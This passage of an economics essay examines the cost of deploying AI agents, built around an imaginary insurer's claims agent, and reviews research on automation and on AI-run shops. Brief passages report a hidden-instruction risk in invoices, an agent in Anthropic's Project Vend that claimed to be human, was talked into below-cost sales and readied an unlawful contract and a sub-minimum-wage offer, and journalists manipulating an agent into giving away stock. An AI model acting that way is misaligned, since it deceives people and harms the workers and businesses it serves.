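Engineers start by giving the agent access to data. The insurer may keep policies in one database, photographs in another and old letters as scans. Tawil described company data as scattered across dozens of programs, often in incompatible or incomplete forms. The agent also needs connections to the software that handlers use. An old claims system may be accessible only through its screens, so engineers must either build a connection to it or let the agent click through the screens as a person would, which is slower and fails when somebody moves a button.

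Some of the information the agent needs isn't recorded in any system. Experienced handlers know which repairers inflate their invoices and which exclusion the company never enforces after a flood. Somebody has to interview them and turn their answers into instructions, and the handlers have little reason to help if the project threatens their jobs. Managers must also redesign a process in which one handler now takes a claim from start to finish. They have to decide which claims go to a person, who approves large payments and how a customer can appeal.

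An AI agent that settles insurance claims needs permission to pay out money, and it reads documents that strangers send in. A fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, so the insurer has to limit what the agent may do and keep a record of what it did. The insurer also has to train its remaining claims handlers, because checking an agent's work is a different job from settling claims.

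Upkeep begins when the system goes live. AI providers release new models every few months, and a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the insurer has to repeat its tests before it switches. If a round of testing costs $100,000 and the new model is 20 per cent cheaper, the insurer saves $96,000 a year on tokens and takes more than a year to recover the cost of testing. If the new model is a tenth of the old price, the insurer saves $432,000 a year and recovers the cost in under three months.

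The person using the finished tool sees little of this. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that a simple interface moves complexity to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists rather than removing it. One example is Morgan Stanley's Debrief tool. About forty seconds after a client meeting, it gives the adviser a summary, a draft email and an updated customer record, work that used to take half an hour. The tool relies on data systems built to satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and an oversight group drawn from several disciplines. The paper doesn't estimate what these cost, but it shows how a manager who has only tried a chatbot could badly underestimate the expense.

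Suppose the insurer's project costs $4 million up front and $1 million a year afterwards. The division below is invented, like the totals.

| Part of the project | Up front | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Connections to old software | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Writing down unwritten knowledge | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Redesigning the process | $0.5 million | – |
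| Permissions and security | $0.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Staff training | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Testing and repairs when models change | – | $0.3 million |
| Total | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |

The $480,000 a year that the insurer spends on tokens is a separate cost, already part of the $23.80.

### $7.29 a claim

Spreading the project over the claims gives

integration cost per claim = (up-front cost ÷ years of use + yearly cost) ÷ claims per year

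If the system lasts three years, the insurer pays $1.33 million a year for the project and $1 million for upkeep. Spread over 320,000 claims, that adds $7.29 per claim and raises the full cost from $23.80 to $31.09. This is still less than the $35 per claim that a person costs, but the yearly saving shrinks from almost $3.6 million to $1.25 million. The project and upkeep together cost nearly five times as much as tokens, and upkeep alone costs twice as much as tokens.

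The remaining saving is fragile. If the up-front cost doubles to $8 million, a claim costs $35.26 and the insurer would have done better to keep its handlers. If the project stays on budget and the system lasts five years instead of three, a claim costs $29.43. (Both figures ignore interest on the money spent up front.)

An insurer with a tenth of the volume and the same project pays $72.92 a claim for integration alone, more than twice the full cost of having a handler settle the claim. The project would lose money even if the agent were free and made no mistakes. Settling 32,000 claims by hand costs $1.12 million a year, so after $1 million in annual upkeep, the insurer would have only $120,000 a year to repay the initial $4 million. A small insurer's project should cost less because it has fewer people to train, but a link to an old claims system costs much the same to write whether 10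 handlers use the system or 100. At these prices, the project breaks even at about 208,000 claims a year, the work of 65 handlers.

### When automating part of a task costs least

A company can also buy a less accurate system and have people finish the work (partial automation), as with the claims agent with a human check. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models the decision as a choice of how much accuracy to pay for. The other two options are to leave the task to people or to buy a system that meets the human standard by itself (full automation).

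In simplified form, the cost of a task with AI is

cost = W × (1 − s × r) + K

where W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, s the share of the task that AI could do in principle, r the part of that share the system actually takes over, and K the cost of building and running it. A more accurate system raises both r and K. The firm finds the accuracy with the lowest total cost, then compares that cost with W and keeps its people if W is lower.

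To work out r, Li and colleagues measured how much uncertainty the system removes. Before anyone looks at an X-ray, many diagnoses are possible. The system narrows the list and a radiologist settles what is left. With H standing for the uncertainty at each stage,

r = (H at the start − H after the AI) ÷ (H at the start − H at the human standard)

If the system removes 80 per cent of the uncertainty the radiologist would otherwise have removed, the model counts 80 per cent of the radiologist's time as saved. Support for this step comes from psychology experiments in which people took longer to respond when they had more uncertainty to resolve. Most of those experiments timed quick reactions or reading, so it is a stretch to apply the result to a radiologist's working day.

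Higher accuracy costs more because each increase in data, training or model size removes less error than the last. Li and colleagues estimated this effect by fine-tuning an image model (training it further for a particular task) in 80 set-ups. For tasks with two possible answers, halving the part of the error that came from too little training took 5.7 times as many training steps. Halving it again would take 32 times the original number.

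The labour saved followed the same pattern. On a two-answer task, a small system replaced 80.4 per cent of the human work, and a medium one, with four times the data and 100 times the training computation, replaced 91.1 per cent. On a task with 500 possible answers, the share rose from 35.1 to 75.1 per cent. Extra spending therefore helped more on the complicated task, but people still had to do about a quarter of the work.

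The claims agent can illustrate this trade-off. Each extra percentage point of success saves about 82 cents a claim, or $261,000 a year, whether the agent improves from 80 to 81 per cent or from 98 to 99. Suppose the first point above 80 per cent costs $50,000 a year in extra engineering, and each further point costs 20 per cent more than the one before. The tenth point costs $258,000 and the eleventh $310,000, so the insurer stops at 90 per cent and keeps handlers for the remaining claims. If ten insurers of this size shared the system, each point would save the group $2.6 million a year. They would pay for all 20 points, because even the last would cost only $1.6 million.

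The saving also depends on how people and AI divide the work. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that most of the gain comes from giving AI the cases it is confident about and people the rest. Showing people the AI's answer as well added little, partly because they made less effort when the answer looked confident. Suppose the claims agent could pick out 70 per cent of all claims, settle them with 99 per cent accuracy and pass the rest to handlers, with no checks on either group. A claim would then cost $15.50 before integration, compared with $23.80 when every claim is checked. The insurer would need 30 handlers and would make no more errors than it does now. The difficulty is in getting the agent to identify which claims it can settle accurately.

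### Why only 11 per cent was worth automating

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, AI that interprets images, because researchers know a lot about what accuracy costs in that field. They used 420 visual tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. In 2023, they surveyed 3,778 people to learn how accurate workers usually are. They called the respondents "domain experts", a generous term for members of an online survey panel who said they were familiar with the occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated how many separate judgments each task involves, such as about 20 for inspecting a light truck, and five researchers reviewed its answers.

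If each firm builds its own systems, the model implies that automation is worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of pay for visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. The share rises to 96.7 per cent if all the firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6 per cent if the whole economy shares one.

The jump comes from fixed costs. Li and colleagues estimate that the engineering for one system costs about $2.14 million up front and $295,000 a year in maintenance. They assume a system lasts five years. Over that time, a firm would have to save the pay of about eight of the imaginary claims handlers, on a single task, to cover these costs. In the model, more than 99.99 per cent of firms automate nothing, and the 10.8 per cent comes from a few very large employers. The cost of inference was so small by comparison that the team used a high estimate.

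Li and colleagues concluded that partial automation is often the best long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only where each firm builds its own system. With one system for the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Even where partial automation comes out ahead at the industry level, the systems take over 93.4 per cent of the visual work on average. If suppliers can spread their costs widely, the model supports the bear case more than Li and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

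However, the figures for shared systems are probably too high, because they spread the cost of development across all users but leave out the cost of connecting the system to each user's data and software. That connection work is the larger part of the insurer's bill. The engineering costs are also uncertain, because they come from a single IBM project that forecast data over time and did not involve images.

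*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reached a higher figure for single firms. It treated automation as a yes-or-no choice and found it worthwhile for 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual tasks, according to a passage quoted in *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*. Adding the option of partial automation should have raised that share, so the drop to 10.8 per cent must come from other changes in the model or its data. Because the estimate roughly halved between versions, it is better evidence of what drives the decision to automate than of the exact share of wages for which automation is worthwhile.

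The 2024 team expected slow change. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, team member Neil Thompson said that even if costs fell by 20 per cent a year, it would take decades before firms could automate vision tasks economically. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes the team's two phases. Firms first automate the tasks where doing so is already profitable, then automate the rest once new business models or large cost reductions make it worthwhile. Companies that rent out general language models by the token arguably offer both.

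### What changes with language models

In the paper's model of computer vision, a firm builds a separate system for each judgment, pays for eight people to label every training image and retrains the system six times a year. An insurer that rents a language model does none of this. The model can already read a loss report, and it can also draft letters or check invoices. Some of the engineering, such as secure access to the company's data, can then serve many tasks. The figure of 10.8 per cent is therefore probably far too low for office work. Language models can also attempt a much wider range of tasks than vision systems, so the paper's finding that vision could replace less than 4 per cent of all American pay does not limit them.

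The engineering cost remains, though, and it was what kept small firms out. It also rises while token prices fall. Li and colleagues had to raise IBM's 2018 figures by 21.5 per cent to account for growth in technical workers' pay by 2024. Using their costs instead of the $4 million project, integration would cost the large insurer $2.26 a claim and the small one $22.63. The large insurer would do well, but the small one would still lose money because the agent saves it only $11.20 a claim.

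Li and colleagues say their reasoning extends to language models, but they didn't test it there. With these models, the rising cost of accuracy probably takes another form. An insurer doesn't pay to train a better model, so it gets part of the improvement for only the cost of testing. But it does have to pay for handling unusual cases. One set of rules covers thousands of claims for burst pipes, while damage from a neighbour's unlicensed builder may need its own rules and tests for three claims a year. At some point it is cheaper to leave such cases to a person.

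### The case for slow diffusion

Electrification is the usual precedent for a powerful technology that spread slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, the effect of electricity was hard to find in productivity figures, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that ran through the building. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. According to an IMF article (2025), the same lesson applies to steam, which brought its gains in Britain only after 1830, and to information technology, which required firms to reshape their administration. An insurer that gives every claims handler a chatbot but leaves the process alone is in the same position as the factory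 owners who replaced only the engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor have built a general theory on such cases. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates the stages with programming: researchers develop language models, companies use them to build code editors, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually software adapts itself to each user. In the last stage, organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of failing to modernise are obvious. They expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if models keep improving fast, because better models don't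 remove these obstacles.

The bear case is right about the obstacles but leaves out the reward for overcoming them. The insurer recovers its $4 million in about 19 months if the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and in seven months if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The old claims system is just as awkward in both cases, but a manager who would hesitate over the first project would find the second hard to refuse. The prospect of profit helps much less when a company can't remove the obstacle alone, such as when a regulator has to change a rule.

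The 40 years is also how long the whole economy took, including its slowest companies. A single factory could rebuild much faster, and offices adopting AI already have computers and networks. The precedent is a good reason to doubt that most companies will reorganise within two or three years, but it is much less reassuring for staff at a large insurer with many routine claims.

### Agents that do the integration themselves

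If integration is mostly engineering, agents may be able to do it. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system for $916.92. In a critique published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the project's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google didn't say how many attempts it took to write. Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents may have reproduced existing code, and Google didn't release the code or records that would show whether they had. The critics still accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

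Writing an operating system from scratch is nearly the opposite of the insurer's problem, which is to make new software work with old software that nobody fully understands. The thousands of lines of instructions matter even more than this difference. The agents wrote the code for $916.92, but people had first worked out what they wanted. In a claims department, that means interviewing handlers and agreeing on rules. Integration is closer to writing the code that serves models to users, which OpenAI's own agents usually failed to do.

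Even so, agents could reduce integration costs considerably. If they did all the work on data access, connections and testing for free, the up-front cost would fall by $2 million and the yearly cost by $600,000, cutting integration from $7.29 to $3.33 a claim. That would save the insurer more than free tokens would. The small insurer would still pay $33.33 a claim, because it would still have to pay for decisions, security and training.

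### Vendors and new firms

Small insurers have a better prospect if a supplier builds one claims system and sells it to many insurers. Before integration costs, the agent saves a small insurer $358,400 a year. If 50 such insurers shared the whole $2.33 million annual cost, each would pay about $47,000. That would leave more than $310,000 a year per insurer for the supplier's profit and for work each insurer must do separately, such as cleaning up its data and training its staff.

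AI developers have started to invest in the business of fitting AI into companies. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from investors, according to ERP Today's *OpenAI Launches Deployment Company to Bring AI Into Enterprise Operations*. OpenAI named the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company among the investors. It said that buying Tomoro, a consulting firm, would supply about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The engineers work inside customers' organisations to "redesign organizational infrastructure and critical workflows" around AI, in OpenAI's words, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch*. A second acquisition in July brought the number of these engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

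The venture supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI is prepared to carry some of the cost of integration, and what its engineers learn at one insurer should make the next project cheaper. But OpenAI has some of the world's best coding agents, and it would probably not have bought two consulting firms if those agents could do the job unaided. The $4 billion would pay for 1,000 projects like the insurer's, but if each project occupied five engineers for a year, a staff of 300 could finish only 60 a year. The venture will therefore reach most companies only if it can turn custom work into a standard product.

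New firms can avoid much of the expense. A new insurer has no old claims system or scanned letters to deal with, and it can write its procedures for agents from the start. The Batch's *Meta Pivots From Open Weights, Big Pharma Bets On AI* (2026) describes software teams organised around AI that build products much faster than traditional teams and whose engineers take on broader roles. This is only one newsletter's account, and it covers the industry most comfortable with AI. Insurance is harder to enter than software, because a newcomer needs a licence, capital to pay claims and enough past data to set its prices. It also starts with few customers, so like any small insurer it struggles to spread its fixed costs unless it rents its claims system from a supplier.

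Tawil reported, however, that the alarmed camp expects competition from firms built around AI to speed up layoffs at older companies, which would have to match the new firms' costs or lose business. A new insurer that began with 1 per cent of the market and doubled its customers every year would have 32 per cent after five years, though such growth would be exceptionally fast. The older insurer's handlers could then lose their jobs even if its own integration project had failed.

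## From single tasks to whole jobs and whole companies

A company that runs mostly on AI needs agents for everything its staff do, including work that nobody wrote down. The fifth premise is that companies can get there by automating one task after another. The imaginary insurer is partway there. Its agent attempts every claim, but 38 of the 100 handlers still check the results and redo the failures. Whether those 38 jobs last depends on what kind of work is left and how it fits with the rest.

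### Why exposure is not job loss

Most economists who study automation use the task model, in which a firm divides its production into tasks and gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a version in which the firm must complete every task before it can sell anything. As AI improves or gets cheaper, more tasks pass from people to machines. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) distinguishes automation from technology that makes workers better at the tasks they keep, and from the creation of new tasks.

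Researchers often rate each task in a job by whether AI could do it or speed it up, then combine the ratings into a measure of the job's exposure. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) separates exposure from adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment, so 80 per cent exposure should not be read as 80 per cent of jobs lost. Suppose AI could do 80 per cent of a claims handler's work, the insurer uses it for three quarters of that work, and it halves the time those tasks take. Handlers then save 30 per cent of their working time, which the insurer may use to clear a backlog rather than cut jobs.

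In a remark that Willison (2025) quoted, Arvind Narayanan raised a deeper objection. He suspected that dividing a job into tasks seems plausible mainly when the job is somebody else's. He noted that radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were still growing, although he knew of no task at which they outperformed it. Radiology doesn't prove that task lists leave something out, because demand for scans may have grown or hospitals may have been slow to change. But people would struggle to list everything they did at work last week, which supports his point.

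### Steps that come in blocks

The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or form a chain by letting AI do several steps in a row and checking only the last. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check only the report. In the model, checking a chain takes the same effort regardless of its length, but a longer chain is more likely to go wrong.

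Suppose a claim has ten steps and AI can do five of them, so the job is 50 per cent exposed whatever order the steps come in. If the five come one after another, a handler checks the AI's work once, which costs $6. If they alternate with steps that need a person, the handler checks five times, which costs $30, as much as having a person settle the whole claim.

Chains can also lead a company to automate a step that its own staff do more cheaply and accurately. Suppose the agent almost never errs on two steps of a claim, but the step between them is a question about coverage that it gets wrong one time in ten. A handler can answer that question for $5. Using the agent would cost an average of $9.50 per claim, which covers a $6 check on every claim and $35 to redo one in ten. Considered alone, the step should stay with the handler. But that would split the agent's work in two and require two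 checks, for a total of $17. Letting the agent do all three steps still costs only $9.50, so the insurer automates the coverage question too.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on which work tasks people give to Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves. AI also did a smaller share of the steps exposed to it when those steps were scattered. The researchers relied on a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The data fit the theory but don't prove that the savings on checks are the cause, because neighbouring steps may simply resemble each other in ways that suit AI.

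If the theory is right, the common advice to divide work by strengths needs correcting. Wang and colleagues, who compared freelancers with agents, proposed giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving people the rest. But under this division, somebody has to check the work each time an agent passes it to a person.

### The last tenth of the work

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch because a rubber seal, an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 for a theory of production in which the quality of the steps multiplies:

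quality of the result = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. If nine of ten steps are perfect and the tenth works half the time, the product works half the time. If all ten work 95 per cent of the time, the product works only 60 per cent of the time.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to workers who divide their time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a claims handler spends 27 of the 30 minutes per claim on paperwork and three on deciding whether the customer's account is believable. If AI does the paperwork, the handler can spend ten minutes on each decision and still settle three times as many claims. Good paperwork also makes a good decision worth more, because the quality of one multiplies the value of the other. Gans and Goldfarb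 conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a similar result for the quantity of output. Their "weak links" model combines the output of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ, as follows:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

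Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

With ten tasks that each produce 100 units, total output is 10. If AI makes nine of them ten times as productive, total output rises to about 53. If it makes them a hundred times as productive, the total is about 92. Even infinite output from the nine would raise it only to 100, and any further gain would have to come from the tenth task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

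Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if their machines had kept improving. Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern, their model projects economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model projects that growth will explode around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

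These results are about output, and they are much less reassuring about jobs. If AI does 27 minutes of each claim and a handler does three, the insurer needs 16,000 hours of human work a year, or ten handlers. Each handler settles ten times as many claims as before and can't go any faster, as the model predicts, but the other 90 have left. To keep all 100, the insurer would need ten times as many claims or would have to let handlers spend ten times as long on each decision, and neither seems likely in home insurance.

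To protect jobs, the weak link also has to be work that people do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects bottlenecks to keep limiting growth after 2030, but thinks most of them will be things like energy. An electricity shortage would limit output without creating work for claims handlers. Bayesian Investor allows for exceptions such as dementia care, and the 2030 date is a guess. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. For employment, the two groups would have to agree on the narrower question of how many of the remaining bottlenecks are human.

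### From 38 handlers to almost none

At the insurer, the human bottleneck is checking and rework. Checking 320,000 claims for six minutes each takes 32,000 hours a year. The handlers find faults in 18 per cent of the claims, or 57,600, and redoing those takes another 28,800 hours. Together that is 60,800 hours, or a year's work for 38 people. These hours don't depend on the price of tokens, so the insurer would need the same 38 people even if inference were free.

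The remaining handlers' work is now worth more to the insurer. Each claim takes 11.4 minutes of human time instead of 30, and all other costs, including errors, come to $12.40 per claim. Before integration costs, the insurer could pay these handlers up to about $119 an hour without a claim costing more than the old $35. But it has little reason to raise their pay while 62 former handlers could do the same work for $60 an hour. A bottleneck raises pay when few people can do the remaining task, such as investigating arson, or when the company needs more of that task than before.

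The 38 jobs may also be quite different from the old ones. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, firms decide whether to combine the surviving tasks into one broad role or split them among specialists, and a skill that had no effect on pay before can become the main influence on it. The insurer could employ 38 people who both check and redo claims, or 20 checkers and 18 experienced handlers, with the checkers paid less. The split would be a false economy if checkers who have never settled a claim miss more of the agent's faults.

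The table shows what happens to the department as the agent improves, with everything else unchanged.

| Agent's success rate | Hours of checking | Hours of rework | Handlers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32,000 | 28,800 | 38 |
| 90% | 32,000 | 14,400 | 29 |
| 95% | 32,000 | 7,200 | 24.5 |
| 98% | 32,000 | 2,880 | 21.8 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as somebody has to check every claim, each extra percentage point of accuracy removes less than one job. Once the fault rate drops below 1.4 per cent, checking costs more than it saves, so the insurer stops. Going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy therefore removes more jobs than going from 80 to 98. One handler might stay on to check a random one in 20 claims, which takes 1,600 hours a year.

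Both recent theories predict jumps like this. Gans and Goldfarb found that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even when machines improve smoothly. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change very little until it passes a threshold, when longer chains become worthwhile and the firm reassigns many steps at once.

A real department would probably shrink in several smaller steps. An agent might be reliable enough on claims for broken windows years before it is on house fires, so the insurer would stop checking one kind of claim at a time. Managers might keep checking for a while out of caution, and in some lines of business the law requires a human decision. Even so, stable employment in a department is poor evidence that its jobs are safe, since the agent may be only a percentage point or two short of the threshold.

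### The case for the fully automated firm

The argument for replacing whole companies assumes that the bottlenecks are gone. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do nearly anything a person can. He thinks most people picture a clever assistant for every employee and miss the advantages that AI workers would have as a group.

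One advantage of AI is that a firm can run a thousand copies of an outstanding model, which it can't do with an outstanding engineer. If the insurer's best handler makes half as many errors as the average, copying her across the department would save $800,000 a year. Patel extends the idea to management, imagining copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing 30,000 middle managers and all following the same plan.

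The copies could also pool what they learn. A handler who discovers that a repairer inflates its invoices may tell only a couple of colleagues, but a change to the agent's instructions would pass the discovery to every copy at once. Patel expects this to make coordination much cheaper and firms much larger. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist to avoid the cost of arranging everything through the market. On this reasoning, a firm will take on more work as organising it internally becomes cheaper. But Patel doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because internal plans can drift away from reality without the test of profit and loss.

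Patel gave himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. His essay also assumes the hardest part of the fifth premise, that AI can do all the work, so it is better read as an account of what would follow if that were true. Copies make the same mistakes, a drawback he hardly discusses. If a claims agent misreads an exclusion, a manager running on the same model may well misread it too. He does see a serious problem at the top of the firm, where the AI executives would have all the information and the shareholders almost none. Someone outside the system would have to check the AI executives, much as the 38 handlers check the claims agent, and the executives' decisions would be far harder to judge.

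Banerjee and colleagues offer a more formal argument. Their Human-AI Substitution Principle is a rule for assigning a single task. In simplified form, the company gives the task to AI when

AI's cost + cost of AI's risks < person's cost + cost of person's risks

where AI's cost includes a share of the money spent on developing the system. The insurer's agent passes this test at $23.80 against $35, and fails it at $121.90 against $80 if each error costs $5,000. Costs in the basic model are proportional to the amount of work, so whichever worker is cheaper gets the whole task, and a small change in price or risk can switch all of it from people to AI. Under further conditions, the company also needs fewer layers of managers.

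The rule itself is close to bookkeeping, but the stronger results depend on explicit assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues assume that extra capability from AI never costs more, at the margin, than extra skill from a line worker. That is doubtful for the last few points of accuracy, given how steeply costs rose in Li and colleagues' computer-vision experiments. It is more plausible when thousands of companies share the cost. Banerjee and colleagues also take as given the number of times a company uses the system, although whether a small insurer can afford it depends on that number.

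Another difficulty is that the model treats each task separately. If Demirer and colleagues are right, the cost of a step depends on who does the steps before and after it, so a company can't apply the rule to one task at a time and add up the answers. The result about management layers holds only if the company can remove a layer without raising its costs, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. The principle works well for deciding who should settle a claim, but it is weak support for the idea that a whole company will switch.

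### Agents in charge of a shop

A few experiments have tested the idea directly. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Claudius had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. In the first phase it lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

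For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database and a stock list that showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" and thought the required procedures were among the most useful changes.

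Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic's explanation was that both ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. This is a small piece of evidence against expecting copies of one model to manage each other well. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other merchandise and had a clearly separate job, was more successful.

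People still had to stock the shelves and step in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over as customers, they manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

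Andon Labs then tried a real shop. In 2026 it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, a credit card and $100,000. By September the money was down to $60,000. That is a loss of around $8,000 a month over five months, about the monthly cost of one of the imaginary claims handlers. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of tokens. A low price per token doesn't make a business profitable if it uses many tokens to sell very little. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* it was "almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

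In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), which also noted that agents have trouble acting when nobody prompts them. Each new claim prompts a claims agent to act, but a manager has to notice unprompted that something needs doing, such as when an employee keeps turning up late.

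The firm's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. But when the café needed a barista, the lead agent by itself advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

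Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described the San Francisco problem in *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Luna could buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff. "She can do all of those tasks individually," he said, but perhaps "a strategic element" was missing. This is very close to Narayanan's complaint about the task model, since an agent can do every task on the list and still run a shop that hardly anyone wants to buy from.

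These experiments are small, and none compared the agent with a human manager working under the same conditions. Many people have also lost $40,000 on a gift shop. Anthropic's staff tried to trick Claudius with a persistence seldom seen in ordinary customers. A shop is also an odd test of office work, since an insurer, for example, already knows what it sells and receives its claims as documents. Project Vend did improve between its two phases, and some of the improvement came from ordinary business software and checklists. In September Andon Labs released Pion, an agent meant to run any company, as a research preview with a waiting list. Trials in more kinds of business should show whether the agents' poor judgment is a general problem or mostly limited to retail.

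### Rivals that avoid the bottleneck

A new company can choose products that don't involve the hardest work, while an established one has to automate the work it already has. For example, a new insurer could put a sensor under the sink and pay a fixed sum whenever it detects a flood. No claims handler would have to estimate the damage or judge whether the customer's account was believable. Insurers already sell policies like this, known as parametric insurance, against earthquakes and storms. But the payment would be too high for some customers and too low for others, and many people would still prefer a policy that covers their actual loss.

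The order of the work can also change. A new insurer could ask for the documents in a form that lets its agent do all its steps in a row, with one check at the end. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with start-ups that all had the same tools and training, and differed only in what their founders learned about reorganising production around AI. They treat it as evidence that companies benefit from new technology mainly when they reorganise, which is easier for a new company.

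Such rivals could take business from older companies faster where office work makes up more of the price. Suppose the average home insurance claim pays the customer $1,000. Handling it costs the old insurer $35, so a rival that handled claims for free could cut its prices by only about 3 per cent. Many customers wouldn't switch for that. The rival could save more by also automating sales and administration, but payouts would remain its largest cost.

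Bookkeeping and translation are different, because wages make up most of what the customer pays. If 70 per cent of a bookkeeper's bill is labour and a rival does the work with AI for a tenth of that cost, the rival can charge 63 per cent less and still have the same amount left for other costs and profit.

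## What cheap AI would do to wages, jobs and spending

The sixth premise is that new demand, for the same product or something quite different, won't create enough work for people to replace what AI takes over. A bookkeeper whose rivals charge 63 per cent less may lose every client. But the lower price may also attract market traders and small landlords who have never paid for bookkeeping, and some of that new work may go to people.

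### When cheaper work means more work

With its agent running, the imaginary insurer needs 38 handlers for 320,000 claims a year. To keep all 100 busy, it would need 2.63 times as many claims, or about 842,000. Its full cost per claim, including integration, has fallen by 11 per cent, from $35 to $31.09. If it passes on the whole saving, the elasticity of demand that would keep everyone employed is

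elasticity needed = ln(human time before ÷ human time after) ÷ ln(price before ÷ price after)

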